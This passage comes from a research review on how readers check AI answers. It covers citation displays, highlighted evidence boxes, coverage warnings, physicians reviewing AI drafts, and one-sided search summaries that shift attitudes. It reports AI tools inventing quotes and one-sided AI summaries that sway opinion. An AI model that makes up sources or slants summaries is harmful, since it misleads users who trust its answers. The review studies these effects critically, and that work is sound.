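In the 2025 experiment, none of the four displays significantly changed how credible people found the chatbot compared with seeing no sources, although ratings in the side-panel group tended to rise with the number of citations. In the 2026 experiment, the display had no significant effect on ratings of trust, transparency or confidence. He and Liu conclude that designers can make people work harder to check sources without losing their trust. But groups of 80 to 90 people are too small to rule out modest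 effects, and Li and Aral needed thousands of participants to detect theirs.

The 2025 experiment also measured changes in opinion. People who saw the side panel moved further towards agreeing with the proposal they had discussed, such as universal health care, than people who saw no sources. He and Liu suggest that displaying sources permanently may make a chatbot more persuasive.

However, the published coefficient of 1.89 describes a side panel with no citations in it, and the model subtracts 0.06 for each citation. People in the 2026 experiment saw about 26 citations each. If the 2025 participants saw about as many, the estimates for a typical person with the side panel would be:

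Change in agreement: 1.89 − 0.06 × 26 ≈ 0.3

Change in self-rated knowledge: −1.93 + 0.08 × 26 ≈ 0.2

So most of the persuasive effect disappears, and so does an apparent loss of knowledge that He and Liu report. The −0.06 is uncertain because it wasn't statistically significant. The model also holds the number of hovers and clicks constant. If a side panel changes opinions by getting people to look at more sources, this adjustment removes part of the effect.

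He and Liu used GPT-5.1 to score the 2026 essays on six critical-thinking skills, including combining several sources, judging the strength of evidence and answering counterarguments. Essays by people with the side panel scored lower than those by people with the collapsible list when the chatbot had given few citations, but higher when it had given many. Based on the published coefficients, the crossover is at about 18 citations, but because the coefficients are rounded, it could be anywhere from 14 to 24. As citations increased, essays by people with hover cards did relatively better on judging the strength of evidence, perhaps because the cards show one source at a time.

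He and Liu didn't assign the number of citations at random. It depended partly on how long people talked to the chatbot, so the people who saw more citations may have been more interested to begin with. A good score for a 120-word essay also doesn't mean the writer caught an error in the chatbot's answers. No display significantly changed how well people dealt with counterarguments, the skill most relevant to noticing a one-sided report.

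### How a highlighted snapshot is made

All of these displays leave the reader to find the evidence on the source page. A highlighted snapshot marks it. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *VISA*, introduced a way to do this with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both text and images as input:

1. A search system retrieves images of pages that may answer the question.
2. The model receives the question and the images.
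3. It writes an answer, the number of the page that supports it, and the coordinates of two opposite corners of a rectangle on that page.
4. Software draws the rectangle on the image, which the reader sees with the answer.

Because the system works from images, it can mark a table, a chart or a scanned-looking PDF without access to the underlying text. But the model produces the box's coordinates the same way it produces words, by predicting what comes next, so the box can be wrong just as the answer can.

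To score a box, the researchers compared it with the region known to contain the evidence:

Overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

A box passed if the overlap was at least 0.5. For example, if two boxes are 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and one sits 10 pixels lower than the other, they share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together, so the overlap is 0.6.

The larger of VISA's two trained models drew a box around the right region 54.2% of the time when given one Wikipedia page that was certain to contain the answer. Adding two irrelevant pages lowered this to 37.7%. With a single page, the model did much better on passages near the top (75.6%) than on tables, lists and figures (36.8%).

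In 43 of the 50 errors the researchers examined, the model had boxed the wrong section of the document. Only four boxes were in roughly the right place but badly drawn. A reader would therefore usually see a neat box around the wrong passage from these errors.

VISA assumes that all the evidence is in one region. *Chain of Evidence* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to questions that need evidence from several pages. For instance, to find out which university the director of *Inception* attended, a system has to find the director's name on one page and his education on another. For each step, the paper's model selects a page, draws a box around the evidence and writes a short question that the step answers.

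The results show that a model can answer correctly without being able to point to the evidence. On questions about Wikipedia pages, GPT-5 gave the right answer 81.2% of the time but located the evidence 31.7% of the time. The researchers' own model, much smaller but trained for the task, scored 82.3% on answers and 80.4% on locating evidence. These figures aren't comparable with VISA's, because a box passed here if its overlap with the right region was as low as 0.3, or if its centre was inside that region.

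Boxes were least reliable when the answer had to be inferred. On those questions, the trained model chose the right pages 99.5% of the time but located the evidence only 38.4% of the time. No single passage states an inferred answer, so the page may contain nothing that a box could mark as proof.

Neither team tested its system with readers. Ma and colleagues suggest user studies as a next step, and Liu, Cui and colleagues report only benchmark results. Their claim that the boxes let people validate each step instantly is therefore still a prediction. The evidence on how highlighting affects people comes from studies of other kinds of highlights.

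### Faster judgements, more errors accepted

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method in which a language model highlights the key facts in a question and uses matching colours for the same facts in its step-by-step answer. The highlights refer to the question rather than a web page, but they serve a similar purpose to highlighted citations because they show where the facts in an answer came from.

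The researchers had 63 students judge whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw highlights and the others saw the same text without them:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
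| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students with highlights took about 25% less time, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. The spread of the students' scores suggests that this increase is unlikely to be due to chance, assuming the two groups were about the same size. The improvement on right answers could easily be due to chance.

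Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise people's overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. The figures in the table imply that this holds if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. At 90%, people would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. Per 100 answers, they would reject about five fewer right ones but accept nearly two more wrong ones. Highlights would therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be with medical advice.

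The same model writes the answer and chooses what to highlight, so if it overlooks a fact, it may not highlight it either. In an invented example, a baker has 40 loaves, sells 25 and then bakes 10 more. The model highlights 40 and 25 in the question, repeats both in matching colours in its answer, and concludes that 15 loaves are left. Every highlight is correct, so to notice the error a reader has to look at the 10, which isn't highlighted.

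### Retrieved passages and AI explanations

Picking out text doesn't always make people accept more errors. In the CSIRO experiment described earlier, Irons and colleagues also had a third group, who saw neither the full article nor the retrieved passages but an AI-written explanation of why an answer was right. The passages had no highlights, but like a snapshot they took the reader straight to the text most likely to matter. The last two rows add this group to the rough breakdown given earlier:

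| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between the three groups, and people in all three were about equally confident. But those with explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as those with passages. They also gave the AI that had produced the answers a higher trust rating, 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.3.

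Irons and colleagues explain this with research on automation, which has found that machines often help when they gather information but can make people complacent when they also recommend a decision. The passages only supplied text, while the explanations usually gave reasons to accept the answer. The instructions may have added to the effect by telling participants that a different AI would check the answer.

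The system chose passages by looking for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer, which also made some errors easy to spot. One answer placed a study in Alberta instead of Scotland, and no paragraph in the article could support that. A wrong answer that reuses the article's own words would be harder to catch.

Passages worked less well for answers that were lists or summaries. For these answers, people with passages accepted fewer than people with the full article, possibly because three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm everything and people rejected what they couldn't confirm. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text but were more likely to miss key information.

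Irons and colleagues left out responses from people who appeared not to have used the supporting information, so the experiment shows how well people judge answers once they look at the evidence, but not how often they would look.

### Coloured quotes

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* that colours can direct people to suspicious citations. In their study, 26 creative professionals developed story ideas about climate change using an AI tool that quoted from 162 research documents. Each person spent 20 minutes with plain quotes and 20 minutes with coloured ones. Green quotes closely matched the wording of the source, yellow ones matched it in part, and red ones hardly matched it. Clicking a coloured quote opened the document at the right place.

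Hovers over citations rose from 3.5 per person in the plain version to 21.4 in the coloured version. This isn't good evidence of a sixfold increase in checking, because 95% of the hovers in the coloured version were over the underlined quotes, which weren't interactive in the plain version. Hovers over the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell to about 1.2 per person.

The number of times people opened a source rose from 1.8 to 2.6. The paper's summary lists this among the effects, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Visits of under 30 seconds did rise significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31. Participants seem to have made more quick checks, but there is no good evidence that they read more.

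Better evidence comes from what participants looked at. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline, those marking a poor match got 3.2 hovers each, compared with 0.9 for those marking a good match. The warnings were also accurate. The researchers reviewed all 84 quotes marked yellow or red and confirmed that 79 were faulty, including 37 that the AI had made up.

The researchers didn't measure whether participants noticed the faults. They also didn't review the other 1,256 quotes, so the share of green quotes that were misleading is unknown. Green shows that the quoted words appear in the document, but they may not support the sentence around them. Trust was 5.1 out of 7 with the colours and 4.6 without them, and one participant said that a score of 100% increased their trust.

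*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 104 employees of a technology company and found that highlights can raise trust without making checking easier. Participants saw an AI answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong, alongside a Wikipedia paragraph. One version highlighted the parts of the paragraph that the AI had used, and another linked the answer to numbered sentences in the paragraph.

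On a seven-point scale, trust rose from 2.6 for the plain version to 3.2 with highlights and 3.4 with numbers. But people found both marked versions harder to check, rating them 3.8 for ease of checking, compared with 4.3 for the plain version. Some said the markings overwhelmed or distracted them. The source was only one paragraph, so highlights could save little searching. They might help more on a long page.

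Everyone saw the plain version first and these two last, after six others that marked errors in the answer. Some of the increase in trust may therefore have come from those earlier versions. The employees only rated the designs, so the survey can't show whether they would have accepted the false parts of the answer.

### When a highlight exposes an error

In the cost-benefit condition described earlier, a highlight lowers the cost of checking (C), so people should check more often. But readers may also take the highlight as a sign of which text matters, and if they skip the rest, the chance that a check reveals an error (d) falls.

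An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose that readers check 10% of statements without highlights and 40% with them:

| Where the evidence of an error is | Errors caught without highlights | Errors caught with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| In the marked passage | 10% × 60% = 6% | 40% × 80% = 32% |
| Elsewhere on the page | 10% × 40% = 4% | 40% × 5% = 2% |

Readers who see highlights check four times as often and catch many more errors of the first kind, but fewer of the second. An experiment that used only errors of the first kind would make highlights look much safer than they are. The size of the loss is unknown because none of the experiments above tracked which parts of a page people read.

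Highlighting is most likely to expose a mismatch when a statement and the highlighted passage give different specific details. If a report says that a trial had 900 patients and the highlighted sentence says 90, the reader can see the difference at a glance. An invented quote is also easy to catch if the system displays a message when it can't find the words in the source.

A highlighted passage is more likely to falsely reassure readers when it matches the report's statement but doesn't show that the statement is true. The source may be wrong, or the report may draw a conclusion that goes beyond several correctly highlighted passages. A qualification may also lie outside the highlighted text, as with the rates of twins that applied only to women using fertility treatment.

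The amount of text marked therefore matters. Suppose a paper says that a drug reduced relapses by 30%, and the next sentence says that it had no effect in patients over 60. A hurried reader may miss this exception if the box surrounds only the first sentence instead of the whole paragraph.

Recent tests of evidence boxes differ on how much a box should include. *DocAttriBench* (2026) requires models to box the entire paragraph, table or figure that contains the evidence. The scoring guide in *CiteVQA* (2026) covers whether an image of the evidence is out of context, but also takes off marks if the image includes irrelevant content or captures too much. Training a model to score well on precision could produce boxes that leave out a sentence the reader needs.

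A larger box still can't show a qualification that appears on another page or in a source the system never retrieved. Designers could instead add background information to the highlight. The next section describes an experiment by Goyal and colleagues that tested this approach.

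## Experiments on incomplete and one-sided answers

Readers can see what an answer includes but not, as Yu and colleagues point out, what it excludes. Experimenters therefore remove something on purpose, so they know exactly what is missing and can measure whether readers notice.

### Answers that lack the necessary background

Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, withheld facts that people needed to check an answer. One question asked which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The AI system answered "Alicia Vikander" and displayed a Wikipedia paragraph about the film. Vikander did star in it, but she is Swedish. The paragraph didn't mention her nationality, so a reader who compared the answer with it would find nothing wrong.

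The experiment used a small language model that is long out of date, so only its findings about people's behavior are still useful. The researchers randomly divided 95 people into four groups, and everyone judged ten answers, seven right and three wrong. People who saw only the first paragraph accepted 89% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones. People who also saw the missing background accepted 88% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. The background therefore reduced over-reliance without making people reject more right answers, whereas the retrieved passages in the CSIRO experiment apparently did make people reject more of them.

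The fall from 61% to 47% comes from few judgements. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 24 people, who judged about 72 wrong answers between them, so the difference is about ten answers. It was right on the threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which wasn't significant.

Missing background also explains only part of the over-reliance, because people who had everything they needed to recognise wrong answers still accepted nearly half of them.

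Some people noticed the gap and accepted the answer anyway. One participant noted that some questions were about two games when the article covered only one, but still chose "certain" because "I think most of the time, AI made the right prediction". That is a sensible guess about a system that is right 70% of the time, but it doesn't justify certainty about a particular answer.

With the background, people's average confidence in their mistaken judgements rose from 3.55 to 3.89 out of 5. Goyal and colleagues call this increase significant, but its p-value of 0.03 is above their own corrected threshold of 0.01. Confidence in correct judgements rose slightly more, from 4.05 to 4.49, so confidence became, if anything, a slightly better guide to who was right.

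A third group saw the same background with the key sentences highlighted. They accepted 46% of the wrong answers, about the same as without highlights, and were just as confident in their mistakes. The highlights came from a dataset in which people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question, so poor highlighting doesn't explain the result. Finding the right sentence was evidently not the main difficulty, at least when the background was only two short paragraphs.

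In the fourth group, some of the background was on the right topic but didn't help to answer the question. People accepted 74% of the right answers when the background was unhelpful, compared with 93% when it was useful. They accepted about as many wrong answers in both cases. A system that automatically adds unhelpful background could therefore make people doubt correct answers.

Goyal and colleagues don't expect their results to apply directly to long, open-ended answers. Each of their questions needed exactly two paragraphs, so the researchers always knew which one was missing. But a research report may lack dozens of relevant facts that nobody has listed.

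### Telling readers what an answer leaves out

A system could also warn readers about a gap without filling it. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested such warnings along with two kinds of information about sources. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of AI answers to 30 questions, with one answer in each pair designed to be better. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

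Each type of explanation accompanied ten of the questions, which gave 100 comparisons per type:

| Type of explanation | Attached to the better answer | Attached to the worse answer | Switched from worse to better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | A list of supporting passages | A statement that the answer has no traceable origin | 23 |
| Statement-level links | Passages linked to each statement | A statement that readers can't reliably check the claims | 27 |
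| Coverage | A note that the answer covers several aspects | A note that it covers only one aspect, with a keyword for what it may lack | 19 |

The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of the 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. The 69 direct switches account for most of this increase. At least 12 more cases must have come from workers who at first trusted both answers equally.

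The first figure is surprisingly low, given that the workers saw a fuller answer beside the incomplete one, which made gaps easy to notice. Someone reading a single report has no such comparison. As a quality check, the workers also had to identify which aspects of the topic each answer covered, and they got this right for 425 of 600 answers. They could evidently recognise what an answer covered without treating that coverage as a reason to trust it.

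Their comments suggest why. Many preferred an answer that was clearer or gave practical advice, even if it was worse by the researchers' standard. Some found broad coverage distracting. One worker saw no benefit in a broader answer when the question asked for meat dishes. This objection is reasonable because an omission matters only if the reader needed the missing material.

The figure of 165 is harder to interpret because the labels made it nearly obvious which answer was better. A worker who read that one answer "covers multiple aspects" and that the other "may miss important points" could guess which one the researchers wanted without looking at either answer again. Even with these labels, workers failed to favour the better answer in 45% of comparisons.

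Coverage notes changed fewer minds than the other explanations, but this is weak evidence that people care less about omissions than about sources. The difference between 19 and 27 in 100 could easily be due to chance. The questions also differed, and those about coverage included matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film, where a missing aspect may not matter much. Łajewska and Balog suggest that workers could also judge the breadth of these answers without help, in which case the note would have less effect.

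The sample was smaller than 300 comparisons suggests, because six workers completed every task and supplied 180 of them. Workers could also change their first rating after seeing the explanations, although they were instructed not to.

All the explanations in this experiment were true, because the researchers had created the gaps themselves. A real system would first have to detect any gaps, and AI judges are poor at this, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. Suppose 40 of 100 reports lack something important, and a system correctly warns readers about ten of them. Of the 90 reports without a warning, 30 are incomplete, so a reader who assumes that a report without a warning is complete would be wrong a third of the time.

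A stronger test would attach coverage notes to single answers and make some of the notes wrong. If people trusted complete answers less whenever a note claimed a gap, they would be following the note without judging the answer. If they looked into the supposedly missing aspect and changed their minds only when the gap was real, the note would have helped them judge the answer. Recording whether they ran a new search would also show whether naming a gap leads people to try to fill it, which a trust rating can't measure.

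### Doctors who check drafts

Professionals who have to sign a text have more reason to look for gaps than crowd workers do. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, published by Biro and colleagues in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 drafts and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

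On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. These ratings have some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted fault. But the results show that people can rate a system highly and still be poor at recognizing which of its texts need correcting.

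Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. The other published figures support this. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem in each flawed draft, and the average number who missed it was just over 13, so no draft can have been much harder than the rest. Four drafts are too few to establish a general rule.

This conflicts with *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, which concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is there. Both findings could be right. If people approve a draft after a quick read, they will miss most errors and omissions. Omissions may be harder to spot only when people check carefully, since someone who verifies every sentence will find most of the errors but has no sentence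 to lead them to an omission.

Clinicians can identify omissions when they have the full record and are asked to look for them. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a surgical team scored AI summaries of 62 patients' charts. The team gave high scores to 84% of the summaries for accuracy and 85% for citing the source documents, but gave 45% a negative score for leaving out pertinent information, a problem that would have been missed if they had scored only accuracy and citations.

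Comparing AI with human writers doesn't fully show whether these omissions matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invented procedure in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had each written up the six incomplete cases by hand, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers take this to mean that the items were unimportant. That is plausible, but the physicians may also have overlooked something that mattered, in which case they would be unlikely to notice it was missing from the AI's draft.

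By contrast, five of the six physicians who worked from the draft with the invented procedure removed it, and the least experienced left it in. It was a single case, but it shows how an addition gives a reviewer something to check, since a physician knows whether they applied a splint.

### Search summaries that give one side

An omission can also make an answer one-sided. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted with 2,004 US adults in April 2025. Each person saw a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the page's twelve results, four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

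For most participants, the page also had a 100-word AI summary. An AI model had written it from those same twelve results, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no new information, and anyone who read the results could see what it had left out. Even so, it changed people's opinions. The averages on a six-point scale were:

| Summary | Attitude (higher = more favourable) | Intention to use or consume |
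|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 3.81 | 3.59 |
| None | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Harms only | 3.05 | 3.10 |

Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by nearly 0.4 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries about harms significantly changed people's intentions or their support for related policies compared with no summary. The researchers report that summaries influenced all three outcomes, but they combined both kinds of summary in their main test, so it does not show this difference.

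Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle. This effect was clear for harms but not for benefits, and position did not significantly affect intentions or policy support.

About 19% of participants answered wrongly when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. The label was in small print, and some may have taken the summary for an ordinary part of the page. The results were much the same without these participants, so confusion about the summary doesn't explain the effect. But this check doesn't show whether the summary influenced people who failed to recognise it, because it excluded them instead of analysing them separately.

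Readers' ratings of their trust in the summary's accuracy didn't depend on whether it described benefits or harms. They found summaries of harms more useful, perhaps because warnings seem more honest than praise.

These ratings can't show whether people noticed the slant. Nobody saw a balanced summary, so there is no baseline for the ratings of the one-sided ones. The question was also about accuracy, and a summary that repeats four true benefits is accurate even if it is one-sided. Ratings of accuracy and bias can diverge, as Li and Aral found, so an experiment on perceived objectivity needs a direct question about impartiality.

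Benefit-framed summaries were more persuasive to people who knew little about the subject or trusted AI more. Both patterns are plausible, since a reader who knows the subject can supply the missing arguments. But participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced those ratings. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after participants had spent about a minute and a half on a page whose results they couldn't open.

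### Summaries that agree or conflict with reviews

People may read the sources before or after an AI summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used Amazon product pages to study how this order affects judgement. They asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product three times on a five-point scale: after the description, after either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and after whichever of the two they hadn't yet seen.

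The researchers made a positive and a negative version of every summary by reversing its judgements, so "easy to use" became "difficult to use". For the reviews, they took either the product's most prominent four- and five-star reviews or its most prominent one- and two-star ones.

The published coefficients imply that an AI summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by the following number of points, for someone with an average rating beforehand:

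| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

The summary had far more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. This suggests that reading the sources can undo much of a misleading summary's effect. However, the experiment showed everyone the reviews, and judging by the browsing records, few people go on from a summary to its sources.

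Negative summaries had the most influence, but the five-point rating scale may exaggerate the difference. Someone who already likes a camera after reading the manufacturer's description can't raise their rating by much, but can lower it by several points.

After each product, participants could comment on whether they had all the information they needed. Wang, Goyal and colleagues classified the comments by hand. The information was sufficient according to 89.3% of responses when the summary and the reviews agreed, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted.

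Every product had both satisfied and dissatisfied customers. When the summary and the reviews were both positive, participants read nothing from the dissatisfied customers, but they were more likely to feel that nothing was missing than participants who had seen more of the evidence. Similarly, in the earlier experiment on merging two schools, people who had half of the arguments felt just as well informed as people who had all of them.

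The result is limited partly because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, commenting was optional, and the researchers classified the comments themselves. Disagreement also seems to have mattered mainly when the AI summary was negative and the reviews were positive. A positive summary with negative reviews made no significant difference compared with two negative sources. Some participants did recognise that they had heard only one side, since people who saw positive reviews asked for negative ones and vice versa.

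Participants also seemed unaware of how much the summaries had influenced them. In about 28% of all cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the AI summary had moved their rating more. The reverse was true in only about 5% of cases. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Helpfulness and influence aren't quite the same, because a summary that someone considers unhelpful might still put them off a product. But the pattern suggests that people will underreport how much they rely on AI summaries when asked.

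Real summaries are rarely as one-sided as these, but they do change the tone of their sources. Alessa, Somane and colleagues found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that language models changed the sentiment of the original in about 26% of cases. According to UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?*, summaries that framed product reviews more positively affected people's behaviour.

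### Whether a slanted answer seems fair

Readers may be more likely to notice a slant that goes against their own views. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), a study presented to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, tested this with answers to political questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter. The researchers told a chatbot to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, with either three citations or none. The analysis covers 66 self-described liberal or conservative Americans. Each saw six screenshots and rated their trust in the chatbot's performance and in its morality, which included its transparency and ethics.

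Compared with answers that challenged the reader's views, the other answers scored higher by the following number of points on a seven-point scale:

| Answer | Trust in performance | Trust in morality |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reader | +0.55 | +0.97 |
| Moderate | +0.56 | +0.85 |

People trusted a moderate answer about as much as one that took their own side. The researchers see this as good news for designers, because a chatbot can earn people's trust without catering to their opinions. But it also means that readers who agreed with a one-sided answer trusted it no less than a moderate one. Only readers on the other side trusted it less, and they may have disliked its conclusion rather than noticed what it left out.

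AI search tools often take the side that a question implies. People who phrase questions to suit their opinions will therefore tend to get the slant they are least likely to object to and, judging by the 2024 interviews, least likely to check.

Citations had no significant effect on either kind of trust, whether or not the answer agreed with the reader. The researchers suggest that citations may not change people's minds about strongly held beliefs, and that someone who distrusts an answer may also distrust its sources. The sample size may also explain the result, since an experiment with 66 people would almost certainly miss an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found. Participants also saw only screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources.

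The morality ratings are at best an indirect measure of perceived objectivity, because a reader may consider an answer well-meaning but partisan, or impartial but cold. A more direct test would give liberals and conservatives the same balanced summary and ask which side it favoured. If each group thought it favoured the other, even a fair summary would look biased to many readers. Telling half of each group that a person wrote the summary, and the other half that an AI did, would show whether the AI label affects how impartial it seems.

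Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, reports on a study in which people with strong conspiracy beliefs tended to respond well to news chatbots that presented balanced viewpoints. Balanced answers may therefore appeal even to people who strongly distrust mainstream sources.

An appearance of balance can also mislead. Wang, Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues (2026) in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarised threads as balanced. A summary that gives each side one calm sentence can describe both positions fairly but leave out how bitterly people disagreed or how many held each view.

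AI summaries may be less slanted than the news articles they summarise. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with summaries from AI-powered browsers. The summaries were substantially less ideologically biased and expressed less anger and fear. The articles supported about 83% of the summaries' sentences. These are measurements of the text, so they don't show whether readers found the summaries fairer.

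The calmer style could even make a one-sided selection harder to notice. Readers can tell from an angrily worded article about a 20 mph speed limit that its writer has an opinion, but they had no such clue in the neutral wording of the invented report described at the start.
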